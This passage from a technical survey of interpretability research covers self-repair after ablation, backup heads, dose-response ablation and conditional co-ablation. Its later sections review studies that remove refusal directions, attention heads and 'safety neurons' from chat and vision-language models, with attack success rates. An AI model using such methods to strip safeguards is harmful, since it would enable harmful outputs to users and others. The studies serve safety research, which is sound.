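McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2 small. They conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks parts of a network, which would have an effect similar to dropout, but they did not test this.

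They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers are allowed to change. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output.

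McGrath and colleagues then measured every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 increased its contribution to the answer. Most other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. For ablations at the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their shares varied with the depth of the ablated layer, and at layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from the MLP layers.

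A pair of toy models separates the two responses. Let $u$ be the input, let $x$ be a part that normally outputs $u$, and let the final output be $y = x + f$, where $f$ is a later part that responds to $x$:

| | Rule for $f$ | Intact model | $x$ set to 0 | $x$ and $f$ both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $f = -x$ | $y = 0$ | $y = 0$ | $y = 0$ |
| Replacement | $f = 0$ if $x = u$, otherwise $f = u$ | $y = u$ | $y = u$ | $y = 0$ |

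McGrath and colleagues call the second case self-repair, a term that later papers use for both. Ablating $x$ does not change the output in either model. Under erasure, $f$ was already cancelling $x$ before the ablation. Under replacement, $f$ does what $x$ did before, and the output now depends on $f$, but only a second ablation (last column) shows this.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced erasure to individual heads. Wang and colleagues had found two heads that lower the score of the right name, and speculated that these help the model to hedge. McDougall and colleagues studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war". An ablation that preserved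 only this mechanism, copy suppression, kept 76.9% of the head's effect.

This explains part of the self-repair in name completion. Once the name movers are gone, earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so the suppressing heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution rose after the ablation. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total rise.

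While the name movers copy a name, a suppressing head attends to that name more and lowers its score. A backup head instead attends to it less, but raises the score of whatever it attends to. When the name movers are ablated, the suppressing heads attend to "Mary" less and the backup heads attend to it more, and both changes raise its score. This circuit therefore contains both erasure and something close to replacement. It is still unclear what the backup heads respond to. Most of them barely reacted to edits of the direction in the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary".

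### Self-repair on ordinary text

These experiments used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on general text, using up to a million tokens per model, in models from several families. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

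Removing a head in the later layers often led to self-repair, but the repair was rarely complete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head. Self-repair occurred even for some heads in the final layer of Pythia-1B, although no other head or MLP layer comes after them.

The explanation for those last heads is arithmetic. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. A useful head tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. $S$ then falls to a smaller value $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more:

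$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other part compensates for its removal.

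Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as only a rough indication. The size of the offset depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the norm of the residual stream fell on 91% of tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. A tester can prevent the rescaling by holding $S$ at its original value during the ablation.

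Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure in MLP layers to small sets of neurons. Suppose an early part adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the early part also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. They call this loss of erasure anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most, out of 11,008 in its layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible change with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

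Rushing and Nanda's results also revise the idea of a backup head. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names in the intact model. They also do so when given the version of the stream that the ordinary name movers read. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do in one task. They may be later heads with the same function, which move names less when an earlier head has already moved them. This explanation can't apply to every head, because other heads do not seem to compensate when some basic types are removed, such as those that copy repeated sequences. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

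### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argued that an ablation has a dose. A full ablation gives only one measurement of how a later part responds, so it cannot show whether that part switches on or responds in proportion to the signal. The paper therefore varied the signal in steps.

The experiments use four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judges whether statements are true or false. Every true statement is paired with a false one that differs in a single fact, and the results include only pairs where the model judges both statements correctly. The outcome measure is the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right answer words minus that of the wrong ones.

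Much of the verdict depends on just one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Setting these neurons to the values they take on the partner statement removed between 52.7% (Llama) and 56.6% (Mistral) of the margin.

Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With midpoint $m = \frac{1}{2}\big(a(x) + a(x')\big)$ and contrast $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, a dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

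$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

If the neuron outputs 4 on the true statement and 0 on the false one, then $m = 2$, $\Delta = -4$ and $a(\lambda) = 2 + 2\lambda$. A dose of +1 gives the normal value of 4, a dose of 0 gives the uninformative value of 2, and a dose of −1 gives 0. For this neuron, zero ablation would insert the signal for "false" at full strength, which does much more than delete the signal for "true".

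A second intervention, nested inside the first, measures what a later part does at each dose. The later parts are directions, each a neuron or a similarly fine slice of a head or MLP layer that writes one fixed vector to the stream. The procedure for a direction $r$ has three steps:

1. Set the core to dose $\lambda$ and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at the same dose, and record the activation of $r$.
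3. Return to the original statement, keep its core at dose $\lambda$, give $r$ the recorded activation, and measure the margin again.

The contribution $E_r(\lambda)$ is the drop in the margin from step 1 to step 3. At that dose, $r$ supports the correct verdict if the contribution is positive and opposes it if negative. The core has the same dose in both measurements, so its own effect on the margin cancels.

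The proposed law is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution of $r$ when the core carries no information about the verdict, with separate values for true and false statements. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly $r$ is coupled to the core. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the contribution of $r$ rises as the core's signal weakens, and the paper calls $r$ a counterweight. If $\gamma_r$ is positive, $r$ reinforces the core and is called a relay.

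Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These 68 directions therefore respond to the core, but the response may not be linear, because the test covered only the slope.

To test whether the response was linear, the researchers fitted each line to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9% of a direction's range. A curve through the three original points did even better. The response is therefore smooth and nearly straight, but other smooth shapes fit at least as well as a line.

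### One neuron in Mistral

Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral-7B promotes the word "false". For true statements its published intercept is −0.404 and its slope is −0.399, so $E(\lambda) = -0.404 - 0.399\lambda$:

| Dose on the core | Contribution predicted by the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact model) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (signal inverted) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
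| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

At +½ and −½ the line predicts −0.60 and −0.20, and the measurements differed from these predictions by at most about 2% of the neuron's range. Beyond −1 the core takes values outside those it has on either statement, and the line's predictions soon become inaccurate. At −7 the line overestimates the contribution by about two thirds.

An ideal ablation of the core sets the dose to 0. At that dose, the line gives the neuron a contribution of −0.40, compared with −0.80 before the ablation. A tester who saw this gain of 0.40 might call the neuron a backup, although it would still work against the correct verdict.

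Ordinary ablations rarely give a dose of exactly 0. Mean ablation averages close to 0 over a balanced set of prompts, but single pairs received doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resample ablation from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on which kind of statement the replacement comes from. This variation could explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda saw, but nobody has measured how much.

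### Recruited by the damage, or released by it?

There are two competing explanations for self-repair. The first is that damage to the main part activates a backup. If so, the backup should stay at its resting level while the main part weakens slightly, and rise only after the signal drops below some threshold. The second is that the main part was already suppressing a response, which the ablation releases. If so, even a small disturbance should produce a small response, and a tester could measure the coupling before deleting anything.

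The dose experiments favour release. Responses changed gradually with the dose, and their slopes tended to be steeper when a core neuron's output vector aligned more closely with the weights through which a later direction reads the residual stream (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). Alignment did not predict the slope's sign. The models showed the same pattern before their chat training. LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much larger figure, because swapping in the opposite value need not shorten the residual stream vector as a deletion does.

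A smooth average does not rule out abrupt switching. Each point averages several hundred pairs, so a direction that switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair could also produce a nearly straight line.

"Counterweight" also covers two kinds of behaviour, because a negative slope means only that a direction's contribution rises as the core weakens, whatever its starting point. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has an intercept of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so the fitted line puts its contribution at about zero in the intact model, +0.10 at a dose of 0 and +0.19 at −1. Unlike neuron 8773, it goes from contributing almost nothing to supporting the verdict, which is what most researchers mean by a backup. Its coupling to the core was already present in the intact model, but measuring contributions there would not have revealed it.

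Name completion divides in a similar way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* repeated its procedure in GPT-2 small with two name movers as the core. Ten heads of the published circuit lie in later layers, and seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. Five of the other six were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.018 and −0.127. The second suppressing head's response was curved at first, but it became nearly straight when the researchers gave the first suppressing head the same dose as the core, so part of the apparent irregularity came from one later head reacting to another.

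The paper takes this as evidence that the backups' response was release all along. That is convincing for the suppressing heads. For the backup name movers, it supports only the claim that they respond gradually, and McDougall and colleagues had already found that these heads raise the score of the names they attend to. Gong and colleagues also saw outsized damage when they removed the name movers and backups together, which suggests that the backups carry some of the task when the name movers are gone. The difference matters for a removal claim. If the ablation only ended an opposition, a second removal should do no further damage, but if another part now produces the behaviour, the tester has to find and remove that part too, which is the purpose of conditional co-ablation.

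Apart from the test in GPT-2 small, the dose law rests on one true/false task, measured at a single token, and it holds only for doses between −1 and +1. The researchers chose directions whose outputs visibly promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the rest of the model. The paper also does not rule out that some parts have almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

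These experiments tested name completion, factual recall, next-token prediction on general text and true/false judgements, but no safety behaviour. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* conjectures that when refusal partly returns after its main direction is removed, this would also be due to the release of standing counterweights, but it offers no data on refusal. The conjecture would be refuted if a part with no measurable coupling to the refusal direction in the intact model began to produce refusals once that direction was removed.

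## Looking for backups after the first removal

The second search, which revealed the backup name movers, works for any behaviour. The tester removes a first set of parts and, with those parts still removed, measures the effect of every other part again to see which effects have grown. Gong and colleagues turned this design into a scoring method, conditional co-ablation, and tested it on the same heads.

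### Scoring the growth in effect

The tester starts with a set $S$ of parts that already appear responsible for the behaviour. The method does not find this primary set, so the tester has to supply it. Every other part $u$ is a candidate. On each prompt, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, $z_0$.
2. Remove all of $S$ at once and record the logits, $z_S$.
3. For each candidate, remove only $u$ and compute its effect in the intact model, $\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}$.
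4. For each candidate, remove $u$ together with $S$ and compute its effect in the damaged model, $\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$.

The first two runs are the reference points for all candidates. Each effect is a list with one number per token in the vocabulary, so the tester needs a way to express its size as a single number. If $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$, the size of a change $v$ is

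$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x} \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

This size is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so its size is 0. Changes to very unlikely tokens count for very little. If the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and a removal lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1, the size is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.

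The score is the growth in size:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

Each head's score is the change in its effect after the removal. A head whose effect grows from 0.02 to 0.09 scores 0.07, while one whose effect stays at 0.50 scores 0, however important it is. The change also captures every interaction between the head and the removed set, as the theory of joint effects implies.

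Each candidate needs two runs, so compute grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers, so it needs 284 runs per prompt, including the reference runs. Scoring the heads on 48 prompts with a single GPU took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and about 6 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

### The known backups in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the three name movers on 96 name-completion sentences. The margin between the right and the wrong name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, but the heads' direct contributions to that margin changed far more:

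| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The known backups account for slightly less than half of the compensation. The 133 other heads include the two that suppress the correct name, so part of their rise probably comes from those two no longer suppressing it, as McDougall and colleagues would predict.

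Gong and colleagues judged the ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, and the best score that estimated each head's importance in the intact model reached 0.665. Most of the gain comes from subtracting each head's effect before the removal. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave 0.758, because heads that always matter then take the top ranks.

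Even with an AUC of 0.941, the top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups, and the top 20 included six. Ranking heads in the intact model by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers reached an AUC of 0.93, so the intact model held more information about the backups than 0.665 suggests. This does not contradict the proof about dormant backups, which covers only measurements of one part at a time.

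The test is partly circular because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model alone to build a second list of heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. Conditional co-ablation recovered those heads with an AUC of 0.983, but the list has only five heads, three of which are also on the original list.

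Another control tested whether any comparable damage would expose the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in lost margin, size of the output change and depth in the model. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, worse than guessing. The ranking therefore depends on which heads the tester removes, not only on the amount of damage.

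### The freezing test

A head can become more influential after a removal without repairing anything. To measure repair directly, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze a candidate at the output it had in the intact model. The candidate then keeps its normal contribution but cannot respond to the removal. If $m$ is the margin, the repair that $u$ carries is

$$\text{repair}(u \mid S) = m(S \text{ removed}) - m(S \text{ removed},\, u \text{ frozen})$$

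Freezing the eight known backups reduced the margin by 0.57, and freezing the eight heads with the highest scores reduced it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation (a standard deviation of 0.37). The response of the selected heads therefore helps maintain the margin.

Freezing a head does not distinguish a backup that takes over after the removal from a suppressing head that relaxes. If frozen, a head that normally relaxes would keep suppressing at full strength, and the margin would fall just as it does for a frozen backup. A second removal separates the two cases. Removing the name movers alone lowered the margin by 0.28, while removing them together with the eight known backups lowered it by 1.30, so the backups as a group do take over some of the work. With all 11 heads removed, the model still ranked the right name higher in 71% of sentences,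 so a claim that removing the whole group removes the behaviour would fail.

Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter instead of deleting them. The average further loss from removing one backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. This agrees with the gradual response in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Head 6 in layer 10 fits less well. Its direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, once the name movers were gone, yet its slope in that paper's main analysis was indistinguishable from zero. It did have a reliable slope under the paper's alternative reference convention, and the two studies disturbed different sets of name movers, so the mismatch is worth following up but hardly refutes the dose law.

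### Completing the circuit, and other models

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the new heads make the circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and compared how much margin each lost. Without backups in the circuit, the losses differed by 0.47. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50. (The paper's abstract gives 0.75 and 0.21 for the gaps and 0.815 for the best intact-model score, but its detailed results give 0.47, 0.24 and 0.665.) A small gap does not guarantee that the right heads were found, since the ranking without subtraction produced a gap of 0.18 with only one known backup in its top eight.

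Only GPT-2 small has a list of known backups to check against. In eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and then the ten heads with the highest scores. The total damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as when they removed ten random heads in the second step. This is a weak test of whether the selected heads are backups, because heads chosen by the best gradient-based score from the intact model did slightly more damage on average (6.86 times as much as random heads, against 6.70), and in GPT-2 small the same kind of score had picked highly damaging heads that included no known backup.

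A second search may also find no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how four models decide whether a sentence such as "The bridge was designed by the" should continue with a person or a thing. The researchers removed the first circuit they found and ran the same discovery method on the remaining connections. In every model, the best new circuit had a faithfulness below 0.0005, on a scale where 1 matches the full model.

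This is good evidence against a compact backup on those prompts, but there was little behaviour left for a backup to explain. Removing the 20 most important connections had already cut faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056, whereas GPT-2 small kept most of its margin without the name movers. The replacement values came from partner sentences that call for the opposite answer, so they may have outweighed a weak backup. According to the paper, a backup could also be spread over many connections or appear only with other prompts.

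### Three rounds of searching for safety neurons

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied repeated removal to refusal in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models have 2 to 32 billion parameters. Their "neurons" include single channels of attention output as well as MLP features, which gives about a million candidates per model.

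Li and colleagues began each round with a screen that takes little compute. For every layer, they trained a linear probe to separate harmful requests that the model refused from harmless ones that it answered. About 2,000 neurons stood out clearly, and the 500 highest-ranked went on to a causal test. The researchers set these neurons, one at a time, to their average values on harmless requests and measured how far the probability of the model opening with a refusal fell across 250 harmful requests.

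As a control, they ran the same test on 300 neurons from outside the candidate pool, spread across the layers in the same proportions as the candidates. A candidate counted as a safety neuron only if its effect differed significantly from those of the controls after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. Its effect also had to reduce refusal and agree in sign with the probe.

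After a round, all confirmed neurons stay fixed at their harmless averages. The next round collects new activity, trains new probes and draws new controls. The search ends after three rounds, or earlier if a round has fewer than 20 refused harmful requests to learn from. These are the results for text requests in six of the models, with refusal rates for directly harmful requests averaged over eight image conditions:

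| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 22 | 7 | 84.8% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34 | 10 | 4 | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 30 | 3 | 98.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50 | 55 | 25 | 97.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64 | 29 | 30 | 98.4% | 71.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40 | 1 | 10 | 72.5% | 7.5% |

Across all ten models, the first round found 539 neurons, the second 215 and the third 127. Stopping after the first round would have missed 39% of the total. The third round still found neurons in every model, and the search ended only because it reached its limit, so there may be more to find. A nearly empty round is a poor reason to stop. In GLM-4.1V, the second round found one neuron and the third found ten.

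Li and colleagues interpret the neurons found in later rounds as backups that stronger neurons had hidden, but their data do not establish this. Each round causally tests only 500 of the roughly 2,000 candidates and removes confirmed neurons from the pool, so a later round can reach neurons that mattered all along but had ranked too low to be tested. The paper also reports the loss of refusal only for the three rounds together. Testing the later neurons again in the intact model would distinguish the two explanations, as the subtraction in conditional co-ablation does.

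The causal test also tends to select neurons that control the wording of a refusal, because it measures only the first token. On 472 harmful text requests, Li and colleagues divided the fall in refusals, as classified by a judge model, by the fall in stock refusal phrases. The ratio ranged from 0.09 in Qwen3.5-9B to 1.88 in GLM-4.1V. In Qwen3.5-9B, removing 100 neurons mostly changed how the model refused.

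### Where a second scan can fail

The first set of heads has to be roughly right. When Gong and colleagues added one unrelated head to the three name movers, the AUC fell to 0.92, and when they added four, it fell to 0.74. Leaving heads out did less harm, since a single name mover still gave an AUC of 0.94.

Sometimes the search finds no first set of neurons to remove. Li and colleagues repeated their search with harmful images and a neutral question. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of these requests, as measured by phrase matching, but no neuron passed the causal test in any of the three rounds. Refusal may depend on many neurons whose individual effects are too small to detect, in which case the search has nothing to silence before the next round.

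A second scan can also miss backups that matter only after several removals. Suppose three interchangeable detectors, A, B and C, give log-odds of refusal of $-3 + 6\min(1, a + b + c)$. After the tester removes A, both B and C still work, so removing either one changes nothing. Both score 0, as an irrelevant part would, so the tester can't use the scores to choose which to remove next. The third detector shows its full effect of 6 only after the other two are gone. The backups in GPT-2 small were easier to find because they responded to partial damage. Their output grew by 3% after the removal of one name mover, 8% after two and 15% after three.

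More rounds catch more of these cases, but they also remove more of the model. Eventually the model may stop refusing because it can no longer write a sensible reply. Three rounds did not do that much damage in Li and colleagues' tests. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by at most 7.4%, and scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models they checked.

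Removing safety components can damage general ability much more in a model trained to withstand such removals. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), ablating safety neurons in a Llama-3 model with that training raised attack success to 78%, but accuracy on harmless tasks fell by nearly 25%. In the ordinary version, attack success reached 88% and accuracy fell by 13%. Because the losses can be this large, the tester needs to repeat the usual controls for general damage after every round of removal.

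## Removing the parts that appear responsible for safe behaviour

The quality of a second scan is limited by the tester's choice of which parts to remove first. For refusal, researchers have proposed removing attention heads, MLP neurons or directions in the residual stream. Removing a direction has the most consistent effect. Results for heads seem to contradict each other, and removing neurons can change the wording of a refusal without making the reply harmful.

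### The refusal direction

The best-known removal experiment is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. It covers 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the stream over each group, and subtracted one mean from the other:

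$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one candidate for each layer at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind. The chosen candidate had to stop refusals when removed and cause them when added, while changing little else.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, with a mean of $(4, 1)$ on harmful instructions and $(1, 1)$ on harmless ones. The difference between the means is $r = (3, 0)$. Projecting this direction out of the harmful mean gives $(0, 1)$, which overshoots the harmless mean. This removal has a dose of about −1.7 on the scale from *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, so it does more than delete the harm signal. Whether a real model overshoots depends on where its harmless activations lie along the direction.

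To test whether the direction is necessary, the researchers projected it out at every layer and token position. This produced the fall in refusals on JailbreakBench mentioned earlier. They counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases, and used Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to check whether the replies were harmful.

In the opposite test, the researchers added $r$ at the layer it came from and gave the models 100 harmless instructions, which the models also began to refuse. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. The researchers conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but "sufficient" has a weaker meaning here than in circuit studies. Because the rest of the model was still working, the test shows that the direction can trigger a refusal but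 not that it can produce one without other parts.

A further test used 159 requests from HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, and a classifier that looks for harmful content. It also varied the system prompt, a block of general instructions that precedes the user's message. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Intact, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
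|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the refusal direction removed, the system prompt makes little difference in the Qwen models, but in Llama-2 70B it lowers attack success from 62.9% to 4.4%. An ordinary change to the input restores most of the safe behaviour in Llama-2 70B, so the removal claim fails for this model without any search. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the content of the prompts does not fully explain the difference. Some of the remaining safety may depend on other refusal directions, which later studies have looked for.

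The removal was fairly specific to refusal. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That test includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that chat models refuse to discuss. The researchers leave open what the direction represents. If it represents harm or danger, removing it deprives the refusal mechanism of its input but may leave the mechanism intact.

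### Two conflicting results on attention heads

Finding a direction in a model's activations does not identify which parts of the model write to it. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, looked for attention heads that support refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, two chat models built on the same base model. For each request, they removed the single head whose absence most changed the model's next-token probabilities, so the head could differ between requests. This raised average attack success from 4% to 64% in Llama-2 and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna.

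Zhou and colleagues also looked for attention heads that matter across a whole set of requests. They measured how far removing each head shifted the main patterns in the final layer's activations, and built up groups by adding one head at a time. Removing the most influential single head raised attack success in Llama-2 by about 60 percentage points. Removing a group of three raised it slightly more, although the group contains only 0.018% of the model's parameters. Studies that prune safety-critical weights had changed 3% to 5% of parameters for similar effects. Removing larger groups raised attack success slightly less, because the model began to write nonsense, which the judge did not count as a successful attack. When the researchers removed each of the 1,024 heads in turn, only a few had much effect.

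These heads seem to have learned much of what they do before safety training. Zhou and colleagues replaced the chat model's attention weights with the base model's, leaving the other weights unchanged, and the resulting model was almost as safe as the original chat model.

Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, reached almost the opposite result in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They scored each head by the share of its attention that went to the system prompt while the model wrote its reply. They then zeroed the output of the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 heads and gave each model 50 harmful requests:

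| Model | Requests refused when intact | Refusals lost after zeroing 20 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 | 0 |

The losses were the same at all four group sizes, and zeroing 20 random heads did not reduce the number of refusals. Because there were so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for Mistral includes a true loss of up to about 13%, which is still far below the 60 points that Zhou and colleagues found in Llama-2.

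### Does the choice of heads explain the difference?

Attention to the system prompt is a poor guide to which heads produce refusals. If the system prompt takes up 60% of the text, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.6 whatever the user asks. The heads that attend to the system prompt may also supply information that the model doesn't need in order to refuse. Zhou and colleagues used no system prompt, and the intact Llama-2 still refused about 96% of harmful requests.

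Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, chose heads by their reaction to the request itself. They wrote 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", and picked the heads whose attention to that word rose most when it was harmful, which they called detection heads. In six models, they zeroed between 1% and 5% of all heads, starting with the strongest detection heads. This steadily weakened the signal that other heads write along a refusal direction, while zeroing random heads hardly affected it. Srivastava and Panda's 20 heads make up about 2% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, which both studies tested, so the amount removed does not explain the difference in results. However, the studies measured different outcomes. Chu and colleagues measured an internal signal, and a weaker signal may still be enough for a refusal.

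In a separate test, they measured actual replies after zeroing detection heads, the heads that write the refusal signal, and a set of safety neurons. The requests carried adversarial suffixes, strings optimised to make a model comply. Removing the top 1% of these components lowered the share of safe replies from 75% to 2% in Llama-3 and from 54% to 40% in Llama-2. The judge looked for harmful content, so a change of wording is unlikely to explain the fall in Llama-3. But the test had no random control and no ordinary requests, and it did not separate the effect of the heads from that of the neurons.

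### Do other parts compensate?

Srivastava and Panda attribute their result to compensation, in which other heads and MLP layers carry enough of the signal when the selected heads are gone. They did not measure this, which would have required recording how the other parts responded, or removing the 20 heads and scanning again. A count of refusals can also miss a partial loss, as in the earlier toy model with additive detectors.

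Chu and colleagues' data contain better evidence of redundancy. They swapped the output of the detection heads between the two prompts of each pair and measured what share of the difference in refusal signal moved with it. The last column subtracts the effect of inserting the harm signal from the effect of removing it, which gives the interaction with the rest of the model:

| Model | Harm signal removed from harmful prompt | Harm signal inserted into harmless prompt | Interaction (points) |
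|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.7% | 18.2% | −17.5 |
| Llama-2 | 30.3% | 65.5% | −35.2 |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% | −36.0 |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% | −20.2 |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% | −40.3 |

The interaction is negative in all six models, as it is at an OR gate. Redundant detectors would produce this pattern, but so would a refusal signal that levels off near its maximum. Removing the harm signal from these heads had almost no effect in Llama-3, which makes it less surprising that Srivastava and Panda could zero 20 heads in that model and lose only one refusal. Compensation cannot explain the whole disagreement, because when Zhou and colleagues removed single heads from Llama-2, the rest of the model did not compensate.

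### Does the method of removal explain it?

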